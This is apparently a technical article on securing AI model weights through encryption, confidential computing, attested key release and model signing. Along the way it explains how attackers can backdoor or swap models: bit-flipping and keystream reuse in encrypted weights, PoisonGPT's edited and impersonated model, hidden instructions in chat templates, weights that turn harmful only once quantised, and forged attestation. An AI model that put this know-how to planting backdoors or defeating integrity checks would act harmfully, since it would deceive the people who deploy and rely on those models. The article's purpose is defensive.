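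A processor needs data in readable form to compute with it, so on an ordinary rented machine, weights and prompts sit unencrypted in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that anyone who controls the host's operating system can read them there. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. The NSA recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing, and describes AES with 256-bit keys as the usual standard.

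Companies adopted protection during computation last. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere added it to a hosting product in September 2026, and that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can now see customers' data. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak anything.

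### Changing encrypted weights without the key

The usual way to encrypt a file with a secret stream of bits is counter mode, in which the program uses AES to make the stream from the key, a starting number called a nonce and a running counter. The operation that combines file and stream, XOR (written ⊕), gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. With P for the original file, S for the stream and C for the encrypted file,

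C = P ⊕ S.

If an intruder flips some bits of the ciphertext C, marked by a pattern D, the owner decrypts it with the keystream S and gets (C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = P ⊕ D. This is the original data P with the same bits flipped, and the decryption program reports no error.

Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For example, the weight 0.015625 is 2⁻⁶. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111001, or 249, and the weight becomes 2²⁴⁹⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²², about 5.3 × 10³⁶. A weight that large can overflow the model's calculations and turn its output into nonsense.

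The bank would probably notice that, but an intruder can make subtler changes. Flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of any weight, even if the intruder doesn't know its value. The intruder only has to know where that bit is in the file, and can work that out from the layout if the model's architecture is public.

An intruder who knows the original file can go further and replace the whole model. Suppose the bank downloads a public model and stores it encrypted in counter mode. The intruder downloads the same model, combines it with the bank's encrypted file to recover the keystream, and uses the keystream to encrypt a backdoored model of the same size. The bank then decrypts and loads the backdoored model.

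Disk encryption generally uses a different method, XTS, which makes chosen changes harder. An intruder who alters one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds eight bfloat16 weights, and cannot choose the new values. But XTS does not detect the change, and an intruder who saved an old encrypted block can put it back.

### Authenticated encryption of a 140 GB model

AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, combines counter mode with a 16-byte tag. Any of the changes described above would make the tag check fail.

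A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which is too much for one AES-GCM message. The 32-bit counter advances once every 16 bytes, so it runs out after about 64 GiB (68.7 GB). If it started again, the keystream would repeat.

Three pieces would satisfy the limit, but a loader should check a piece's tag before using any of it, so it would have to hold tens of gigabytes of unchecked weights. Chunks of 64 MiB are more practical. The company needs 2,087 of them for its 140 GB of weights, with the last holding about 11 MB. An intruder's chance of forging a tag for one chunk is at most about one in 2¹⁰⁶ per attempt. A 16-byte tag and a 12-byte nonce for every chunk add only 58 kilobytes in total.

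Splitting the file creates new ways to tamper with it, because each tag protects only its own chunk. An intruder with write access could swap chunks 40 and 41, and both tags would still match. The intruder could also delete chunks from the end. A loader would probably detect missing layers in a model, but a shortened dataset can look like a complete, smaller one. If the deleted records were the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, the company would train a less safe model without knowing it. If two versions of the file share a key, an intruder could also replace chunk 40 of the new version with chunk 40 of the old one.

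AES-GCM can include extra, unencrypted information when it calculates the tag. For each chunk, the company includes the model's name, its version, the chunk number and the total number of chunks, such as "version 5, chunk 40 of 2,087". The loader supplies the values it expects when it checks the tag. The check then fails for any chunk that someone has moved or taken from an older version, and the total shows how many chunks there should be. As with signed datasets, the loader also needs the required version number from a trusted source. Otherwise, an intruder could substitute all of version 4.

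Decryption takes little time. Asad and Grunseid measured a maximum speed of about 13.9 GB per second for AES-256-GCM on one core of a recent server processor. At that speed, one core would decrypt the model in ten seconds, and several cores can decrypt different chunks at once. Reading the file from disk may well take longer than decrypting it.

Encryption is not a standard part of model files. Safetensors, a common format for published weights, has no built-in encryption, so a company that wants to encrypt its weights has to put the file in a separate encrypted container. Apple's Core ML, a format for models inside apps, has however let developers ship encrypted models since 2020.

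### Nonces and data keys

A program must never use the same nonce twice with the same key. If it does, both files are encrypted with the same keystream, and XORing the encrypted files cancels it out: C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. Suppose a company encrypts a public base model and its own fine-tuned version with the same key and nonces. Anyone who obtains both encrypted files can XOR them with the public model to recover the private weights. In AES-GCM, reuse can also reveal a secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which lets an attacker forge valid tags for altered files.

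The company can avoid this by creating a new random key, called a data key, for every version and using the chunk number as the nonce. A job that crashes halfway needs a new key when it restarts. If staff have changed the weights and reuse the old key, chunk 1 will have the same key and nonce as before but different contents.

A master key protects the data keys and stays inside a cloud provider's key service or a hardware security module, a device built so that keys cannot leave it. The module encrypts the 32-byte data key, and the company stores this "wrapped" key beside the model. To load the model, a program sends the module a request to unwrap the data key, which the module can reject or log. When the company replaces its master key, it rewraps 32 bytes instead of re-encrypting 140 GB. The company can also make every backup of a model unreadable by destroying all copies of the data key,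 a deletion method included in the NSA's advice on retiring drives.

Rewrapping does not help if someone has already copied the data key. The company then has to re-encrypt the model with a new key, and anyone who has the old key can still read a stolen copy of the old file.

### What to sign

Encrypted weights still need a signature, because anyone who holds the data key can make valid tags. The company can sign a digest of the weights before encrypting them, or a digest of the encrypted file.

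A signature on the unencrypted weights identifies the model that will run and stays valid when the company changes encryption keys, but only someone with the decryption key can check it. If the company publishes the weights' digest, anyone who suspects which model is in the file can hash that model and confirm the guess.

A signature on the encrypted file lets a mirror site or storage administrator reject a changed copy without having the decryption key. But each re-encryption requires a new signature. With AES-GCM, someone who chooses two keys in advance can also build one encrypted file that decrypts to different contents under each key and passes the authentication check both times. A dishonest supplier could try to use such a file to show an auditor one model and give a customer another under the same signature.

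The bank should therefore rely on the signature on the original weights. The company can put that signature inside the encrypted file to avoid publishing the digest, and can also sign the encrypted chunks if people without the key need to check them.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

Sometimes a customer insists on running a model on its own servers, but the developer does not want the customer to copy the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a draft standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a key service, or broker, withholds the decryption key until the customer's machine shows that it meets the developer's conditions. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's chief platform officer,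 Imran Siddique, gives more of the details. The process goes as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves a program for running them. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the accepted measurements, which are hashes of the approved software. The developer and the custodian, who operates the broker, both sign it.
2. The customer starts the program in a TEE, and the program asks the broker for a challenge, a random value for one use only.
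3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the program's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies a signed report as well.
4. The broker checks that the reports come from genuine hardware, that nobody has revoked the relevant certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the list.
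5. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.
7. The program renews its authorisation at set intervals. If a renewal lapses, it has to stop and erase the key.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the temporary key stops them from forwarding someone else's, since only the program that made the key pair can open the reply. The broker must also have the accepted manifest in advance, because an attacker could otherwise submit a different one validly signed with their own keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows nearly the same sequence and adds unexpected firmware and disabled security features as grounds for refusal.

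Siddique ran a small example with made-up hardware reports and a placeholder key. The broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. Pogorelec notes that the public demonstration runs the broker and the model program in one ordinary process, and that the 91 tests supplied with the standard skip the GPU signature check. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public tests are good evidence that the rules work as written, but the evidence that the exchange works on real hardware is OPAQUE's own account.

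The measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, the customer can use it. The renewal in step 7 also depends on the program erasing the key and on a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) also treats key release as a lease that expires unless the machine supplies fresh evidence. It distinguishes trust in the running machine from trust in the files it loads, because an approved program can load a poisoned model, and a compromised machine can run a trusted one. It proposes that the broker require evidence of both, including evidence about the system that built the model. These checks would still miss poisoning if a developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data using a properly attested build system.

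Renewing a lease is hardest for machines that often lose their connection, such as those in vehicles or remote factories. A short lease lets the developer withdraw access quickly but shuts the model down during a network failure. A long lease keeps the model running, even on a machine that someone has compromised. Microsoft recommends that disconnected machines check evidence locally and postpone risky operations they cannot verify.

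### Measured costs on confidential GPUs

Two studies from 2026 reached rather different results on how much confidential computing slows a language model. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla's Anonym ran two models on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

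They report drops in output speed of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Measured against the normal speed, the drops are 15% and 17%. The larger figures show how much extra capacity a company needs to make up the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15–25%.

Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight newer B200 GPUs and found performance losses of about 1–3% after tuning. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, but they explain the slowdown in detail and tested their explanation. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a command. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step of text generation ran 2.4 times slower in confidential mode. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the loss fell to 4%.

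With several GPUs, the traffic between them is also encrypted. Large transfers lose roughly a tenth of their speed, so the overall slowdown depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Training involves a lot of communication, and it lost 10–13% of its speed.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
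| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
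| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41–43 billion weights | 10–13% |

The 1–3% loss is realistic only for a team that can adapt its software and whose model writes fairly long answers. With 256-token answers, the eight-GPU loss rose to about 14%. A company that switches on confidential mode without adapting its software should expect losses closer to the H100 results, or worse. The two studies used different GPUs, models and software, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

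Loading also slows down. Asad and Grunseid report that copying data to a GPU in confidential mode ran at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 normally. At those rates, the 140 GB model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it does for one that keeps switching models.

Neither study tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues even had Secure Boot, which checks software as a machine starts, turned off.

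### Attacks on trusted execution environments

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, published in October 2025, on the processors that confidential GPUs rely on. The researchers read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine.

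The researchers extracted the key that an Intel server uses to authenticate its attestation reports, even though Intel's own system rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports for programs running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside a TEE, and recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest processors. A broker that received a forged report would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, and would send the data key to the attacker. Pogorelec makes the same point about the Weight Custody Manifest, and says OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

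The underlying weakness resembles nonce reuse. Server processors encrypt memory without a fresh nonce for each write, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bits. Someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server design is intended to support 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

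TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek, those worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no mitigation. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers firmware updates against another attack that the company classes as physical and out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) adds that current AMD firmware checks for one kind of memory manipulation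 at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report.

The makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company's guarded data centre, where an attacker would need an insider or a break-in. It is much less reassuring for a model on the customer's own servers, where the developer wants protection from the customer, who can open the machine and attach any equipment. OPAQUE proposes its standard mainly for this use, so the developer should treat attested key release on such machines as an obstacle to copying and keep the contract and the right to inspect the site.

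Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack published in 2026 that gives a malicious cloud host full read and write access to the memory of virtual machines that AMD's technology should protect. With write access, the host could alter weights after the program has checked every tag and signature. The host can also forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. These results suggest that guarding the building is not enough, although a manufacturer can fix some software flaws with updates.

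One response to the physical attacks is to verify who owns the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a statement, signed by the owner, that a particular Intel machine belongs to them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version that also covers AMD and Arm. The organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the broker compares it with the identifier in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests this added about five milliseconds. An attacker who has stolen an attestation key from another machine still fails the check, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to the other machine's identifier.

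A developer could use this to release weights only to machines in data centres it trusts. It does not help if the developer is worried about the machine's owner.

### Looking for poison in encrypted files

Encrypting a dataset keeps out people who would inspect it for poisoning as well as people who would steal it. Carlini and colleagues could measure how many images in LAION-400M an attacker might replace because anyone could download the list of image addresses. If a curator releases a dataset only in encrypted form, outsiders can check that a file has not changed but cannot search it for false labels or suspicious text.

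The bank has the same problem with encrypted weights. It can test the model with questions, but it cannot examine the weights, and ordinary questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model's supplier among the threats confidential computing does not protect against, and suggests that customers with strict requirements may need source review or an outside audit.

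The developer could scan the data and weights before encrypting them and sign the results, which the bank would have to take on trust. Alternatively, both sides could agree on a scanning program and have the broker release the decryption key to that program inside a TEE. The scanner would return a short list of findings but not the weights. The bank would then know which scanner had run, provided the TEE was sound, but a clean result would cover only the kinds of poison the scanner can find.

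## Signing a trained model and checking it before use

Before the bank loads a model, it needs to know that it has exactly the files the company released. A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, which may fill several large files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and often a chat template, which puts a user's message into the layout the model learned during training. If the company signed each file separately, users could mix genuine files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Developers therefore sign one manifest for the whole folder.

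### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and formalised the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format and developers do not have to repackage anything. Signing takes five steps:

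1. The program hashes every file in the folder, normally with SHA-256. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest, in a fixed order, and computes one overall digest from the list.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, an open format for claims about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has to identify its subject and the type of claim.
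4. It places the statement in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) and signs it. The signature covers the statement and its declared type, with the length of each written first, which avoids the ambiguity in Dahme's record hashes.
5. It attaches what a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file, usually model.sig.

This is a simplified manifest for version 5 of the company's code-writing model, with shortened, made-up digests:

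```
subject
  name     code-model-v5
  digest   7d10…e2
predicateType
  model signature, version 1.0
predicate
  serialization
    whole files, sha256
  resources
    chat_template.jinja        9e27…5a
    config.json                41bc…09
    model-1-of-2.safetensors   c85d…30
    model-2-of-2.safetensors   1fa6…b4
    tokenizer.json             d392…8e
```

The manifest records the hashing method because hashing a file in one-gigabyte pieces gives a different digest from hashing it whole. A verifier must repeat the signer's method, then compare both the file list and the overall digest, according to hsiangjenli in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*. Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), puts the file list under the subject instead, but this doesn't affect the check.

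### Checking the folder

The bank's program first reads the key or certificate in model.sig, confirms that it leads back to an authority the bank trusts, and checks the signer's name against the bank's policy. It then checks the signature on the manifest. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, found that verification took only about six milliseconds on top of the hashing, so the program can reject a model from an untrusted signer before hashing 140 GB.

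Next, the program hashes the files on the disk and compares them with the manifest. The sample folder could fail in any of these ways:

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on the disk | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 41bc…09 | None | Missing file |
| chat_template.jinja | 9e27…5a | 03d8…c1 | Changed file |
| helper.py | None | 6fa0…77 | Extra file |

The bank should refuse to load the model in all three cases. Extra files can be dangerous because some loaders run Python code they find in the folder, so an attacker could add a program without changing any signed file.

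Red Hat used Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM, to demonstrate what happens when a file is missing. The tool first reported "Verification succeeded", then "Signature mismatch" after Red Hat deleted config.json. The second message is a little misleading, because the signature was still valid for the manifest, but the folder no longer matched it.

Users can leave some files out of the check. IBM's instructions for Granite exclude two items used by the version-control program Git. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that someone who needs only one of several weight formats in a folder can check that one alone. In both cases, the loader must not open anything the check skipped.

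The program should also refuse to load the model if the signature is missing or the checker crashes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) includes this rule in its proposal for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file, model.sig, so a program that only prints a warning gives no protection. Refusing to load the model lets the attacker keep it offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The check need not slow the service down much if the model is hashed during the download. For a 140 GB model, this added less than 0.1% to the time, compared with 53% for a separate pass afterwards.

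CoSAI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds checks when a model is uploaded to a hub and when a developer uses it to build another model.

### Keys, certificates and logins

The simplest way to sign is with a long-lived key. The company signs every release with the same private key, and the bank has to get the matching public key from somewhere an attacker does not control. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three. A user who kept the certificate from an earlier download, or confirmed it another way, would notice the change.

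A company can instead run its own certificate authority, which issues a certificate to each team or release server. The bank installs the authority's root certificate once. The company can then replace a server's key without contacting its customers, and can revoke a certificate before it expires. The bank has to trust the company to issue certificates only to the right people, and the bank has to keep its own copy of the revocation list up to date.

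Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign models without storing a private key. A developer logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The signing program makes a new key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the developer's identity. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log, and then no longer needs the private key. Rekor returns proof that the entry is in its Merkle tree, and the program saves the proof in model.sig.

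The certificate will almost certainly have expired by the time the bank checks the model, so the bank relies on the recorded signing time, which shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

An automated build can log in too. On GitHub's build service, its identity is the path of its workflow file, so the bank can require that a model came from the company's release workflow, not just from someone at the company. Anyone who can edit that workflow can also get a signature from it.

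| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What an attacker can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The source of the public key, and that the owner has never lost the private key | Sign anything until every verifier stops accepting the key |
| Company's own certificate authority | The root certificate, the staff who issue certificates, and a current revocation list | Sign until the company revokes the stolen certificate and verifiers learn of it |
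| Sigstore | The login provider, Fulcio, Rekor, and the signer to watch the log | Get new certificates until the owner recovers the login, leaving a public record each time |

Meiklejohn and colleagues report that Sigstore signatures can be checked entirely offline, whereas Kliukovkin recommends ordinary keys or certificates for isolated networks because Sigstore verification needs the public service. The two accounts probably differ because offline checking requires some setup. The proof for each model is in the model.sig file, but the verifier also needs current copies of Sigstore's own public keys.

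Sigstore is probably the safest default for small teams that publish openly, because they are unlikely to guard a key for years or maintain a revocation list. But its log is public, so anyone can see who signed a model and when. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders cannot monitor the log.

### The claimant model

CoSAI, an industry group, recommended in September 2025 that developers and users treat every signed record as a claim by a named party. In this "claimant model", a user first decides whether to trust the claimant, then checks the signature, and then relies on the claim. If the claim is false, the signature shows who made it, and the user can trust that party less in future.

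CoSAI describes three types of claim. In an integrity claim, the company states that model X has a particular digest. In a provenance claim, it states that it made X by running a particular process on particular inputs. A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as its score on a coding benchmark. Other parties can sign claims about the same digest, so the bank could require a benchmark result signed by an outside auditor as well as the company's own signature.

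The approach depends on someone detecting false claims, which is much easier for some claims than others. Anyone with the files can check an integrity claim, and the bank can rerun a benchmark, but it usually cannot repeat the training to check a provenance claim. The threat of a damaged reputation also does little to deter an attacker who uses a throwaway identity or someone else's key.

So far, OMS signatures are used mainly for integrity claims. CoSAI's paper describes signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the tool, and Maruseac and colleagues describe the field for extra information the same way.

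### A valid signature from the wrong signer

Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a bank checking a model must specify whose signature it expects. The OMS tool has no default for this, and users must supply both the signer's identity and the login provider. For Granite, IBM tells users to require one particular IBM address and IBM's own login service.

PoisonGPT, a demonstration from 2023, shows why the publisher's name needs careful checking. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They left its other behaviour almost unchanged, and its score on a standard benchmark changed by about 0.1%. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a popular model hub, under the name "EleuterAI",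 without the "h". Meiklejohn and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as an early attack on the model supply chain.

Nobody altered EleutherAI's own files, so a signature on them would have stayed valid. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their version under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". Signing would have protected only users who required a signature from EleutherAI and had not copied the signer's name from the fake model's page.

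A developer's real account name can also pass to someone else if the developer deletes the account and the hub lets another person register the name. Programs that still refer to the name will then download the new owner's models, and automatic signing could give those models valid signatures. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's hub, Kaggle, signed each upload using the uploader's account identity. Unless the hub distinguishes the old owner from the new one, the new owner can sign under the old name.

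When a platform signs models at upload, anyone who steals an account can upload a model and get a valid signature for it. A leaked access token could be enough, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 of them for Hugging Face. An impostor's own account also gets a "signed" label, so users have to read the signer's name closely to get the benefit OpenSSF suggests, which is no longer having to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor.

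A model can carry a valid signature from the right signer and still be the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage can supply last year's version, which has a known flaw, or a different model from the same company. Either will pass the bank's check if its policy names only the signer. CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true of altered files if users always check signatures, but the hub could still supply an old signed version.

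Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version. For a stricter check, the bank can put the exact digest it expects in its settings. This blocks every substitution, but someone has to update the digest for each release, and the bank still won't learn that a newer version exists. Some software updaters solve this with a signed list of current versions that soon expires, so an attacker who withholds a new list eventually causes an error. Kliukovkin leaves this question open for models.

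### Late signing, unsigned files and unsafe formats

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. CoSAI warns that an insider could change a model before that point, and recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If no approved step changes the files between the two signatures, the signed digests should match. If optimisation changes the weights, the company needs to sign the optimised model and record which model it was made from.

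Early signing does not help if the attacker interferes with training. Google (2025) states that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention 2024 press reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

Some developers sign the weights but leave out smaller files, such as templates and metadata, that they expect to edit later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses these files. For example, someone could create a backdoor without changing the weights by editing a chat template to add a hidden instruction whenever a message mentions a certain company. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. The paper reports that developers rarely do this on open hubs, where they treat templates as code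 they can freely adjust.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes how a changed tokenizer can split dangerous words differently, and how an adapter, a small file of additional weights, can alter behaviour while the base model stays the same. OMS covers these files if they are in the folder when the company signs it. They remain a risk if the company excludes them or the bank gets them from somewhere else.

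The file format can be dangerous too. Pickle, an older Python format for saving weights, can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. If malware on a developer's computer adds such instructions before signing, the bank will find a valid signature and then run them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a policy that a user can enforce regardless of the signature. Safetensors files are safer because they hold only numbers and a description of their layout. But converting a pickle file to safetensors changes its digest, so the new file needs its own signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues also note that attacks have targeted conversion services.

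### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. The copy stores most weights in about four bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes it, and its digests are completely different from those of the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the copy identifies who made it but does not show that it is faithful to the original.

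A user could test this by repeating the quantisation and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined whether popular copies come with enough information to do so. In August 2026 they checked the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantised models, of which 198 had suitable files. None of the 198 met their standard, because none recorded the compiler and processor settings, which GGUF has no field for. The original weights and other input data appeared to be available for 148 of them.

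The settings affect rounding. To compute a × b + c, some programs round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This small difference can change how the quantiser scales a block of weights, and so which bytes it stores.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they could reproduce one. When they also supplied the rounding setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. They had to use the publisher's calibration file because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different values.

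Making the compiler always round twice removed the differences between the machines compared, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested. So the result of zero out of 198 mostly reflects poor records, and publishers could fix much of the problem with little effort.

Accepting an approximate match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for honest rounding differences, and the statistical check missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match does not show that the model is safe, because an attacker can design full-size weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. An honest quantisation will then reproduce the harmful model exactly.

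A fine-tuned model also needs a new signature from whoever fine-tuned it. CoSAI recommends linking each signature to the one on the earlier model, so that the bank can trace a model through its earlier versions. Adapters make this harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a system may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it is running. Each part can have a valid signature even if nobody has approved the combination.

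### Changes after the check

Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, when a server starts, and leaves them in a storage area that other programs running alongside the model may be able to reach. A malicious program with access to that area, or an administrator, could change the files before the model loads. If the model program crashes and restarts while the server keeps running, it loads the files again without a new check. The bank can reduce this risk by reading the files into memory, hashing those bytes and loading the model from the same copy, as with datasets.

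The signature file does not protect weights already in memory. The bank could hash them again at intervals, and the GPU hashing that Gan and Ghodsi developed would make this faster. But an intruder who controls the machine can also change the checking program. A trusted execution environment protects better against such an intruder, though its hardware can be attacked too.

### Stolen keys and insiders

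A company should assume that an intruder will eventually reach the servers it uses to release models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had put it through a security review and not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

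The test was easier than a real attack would be because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is good evidence that even a carefully designed network needs further defences behind it, though it does not show that someone using the public version could break into a bank. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called on organisations to reassess their resilience. Model hubs are also targets, and OpenAI has referred in passing to the exploitation of Hugging Face.

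If the company keeps its private key in a file on a release server, an intruder can copy the key and sign models from anywhere. A hardware security module prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the server can still use the module to sign a tampered model, just as the release program would use it to sign a real one. The OMS tool works with these modules, although its October 2025 version accepts only elliptic-curve keys from them, which a large quantum computer could break.

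Requiring more than one approval makes it harder for an intruder to get a tampered model signed. The company could set the signing module to sign only after two employees approve. Or it could issue two signature files, one from the training system and one from a release manager, and have customers require both. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that SLSA, a framework for building software securely, puts two-person review at its highest level. The approvers need to get the model's digest from separate sources. If both read it from the same compromised server, they will approve the intruder's model.

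The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is an argument for independent checks like these. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but neither a hardware module nor a ten-minute certificate would have stopped it.

A company can spot a forged release in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, by comparing the entries under its own identity with its list of approved releases. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims that this means a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them. That claim is too strong, because someone still has to read the log. The OMS tool also logs only Sigstore signatures, so a thief who signs with a stolen long-lived key leaves no public record.

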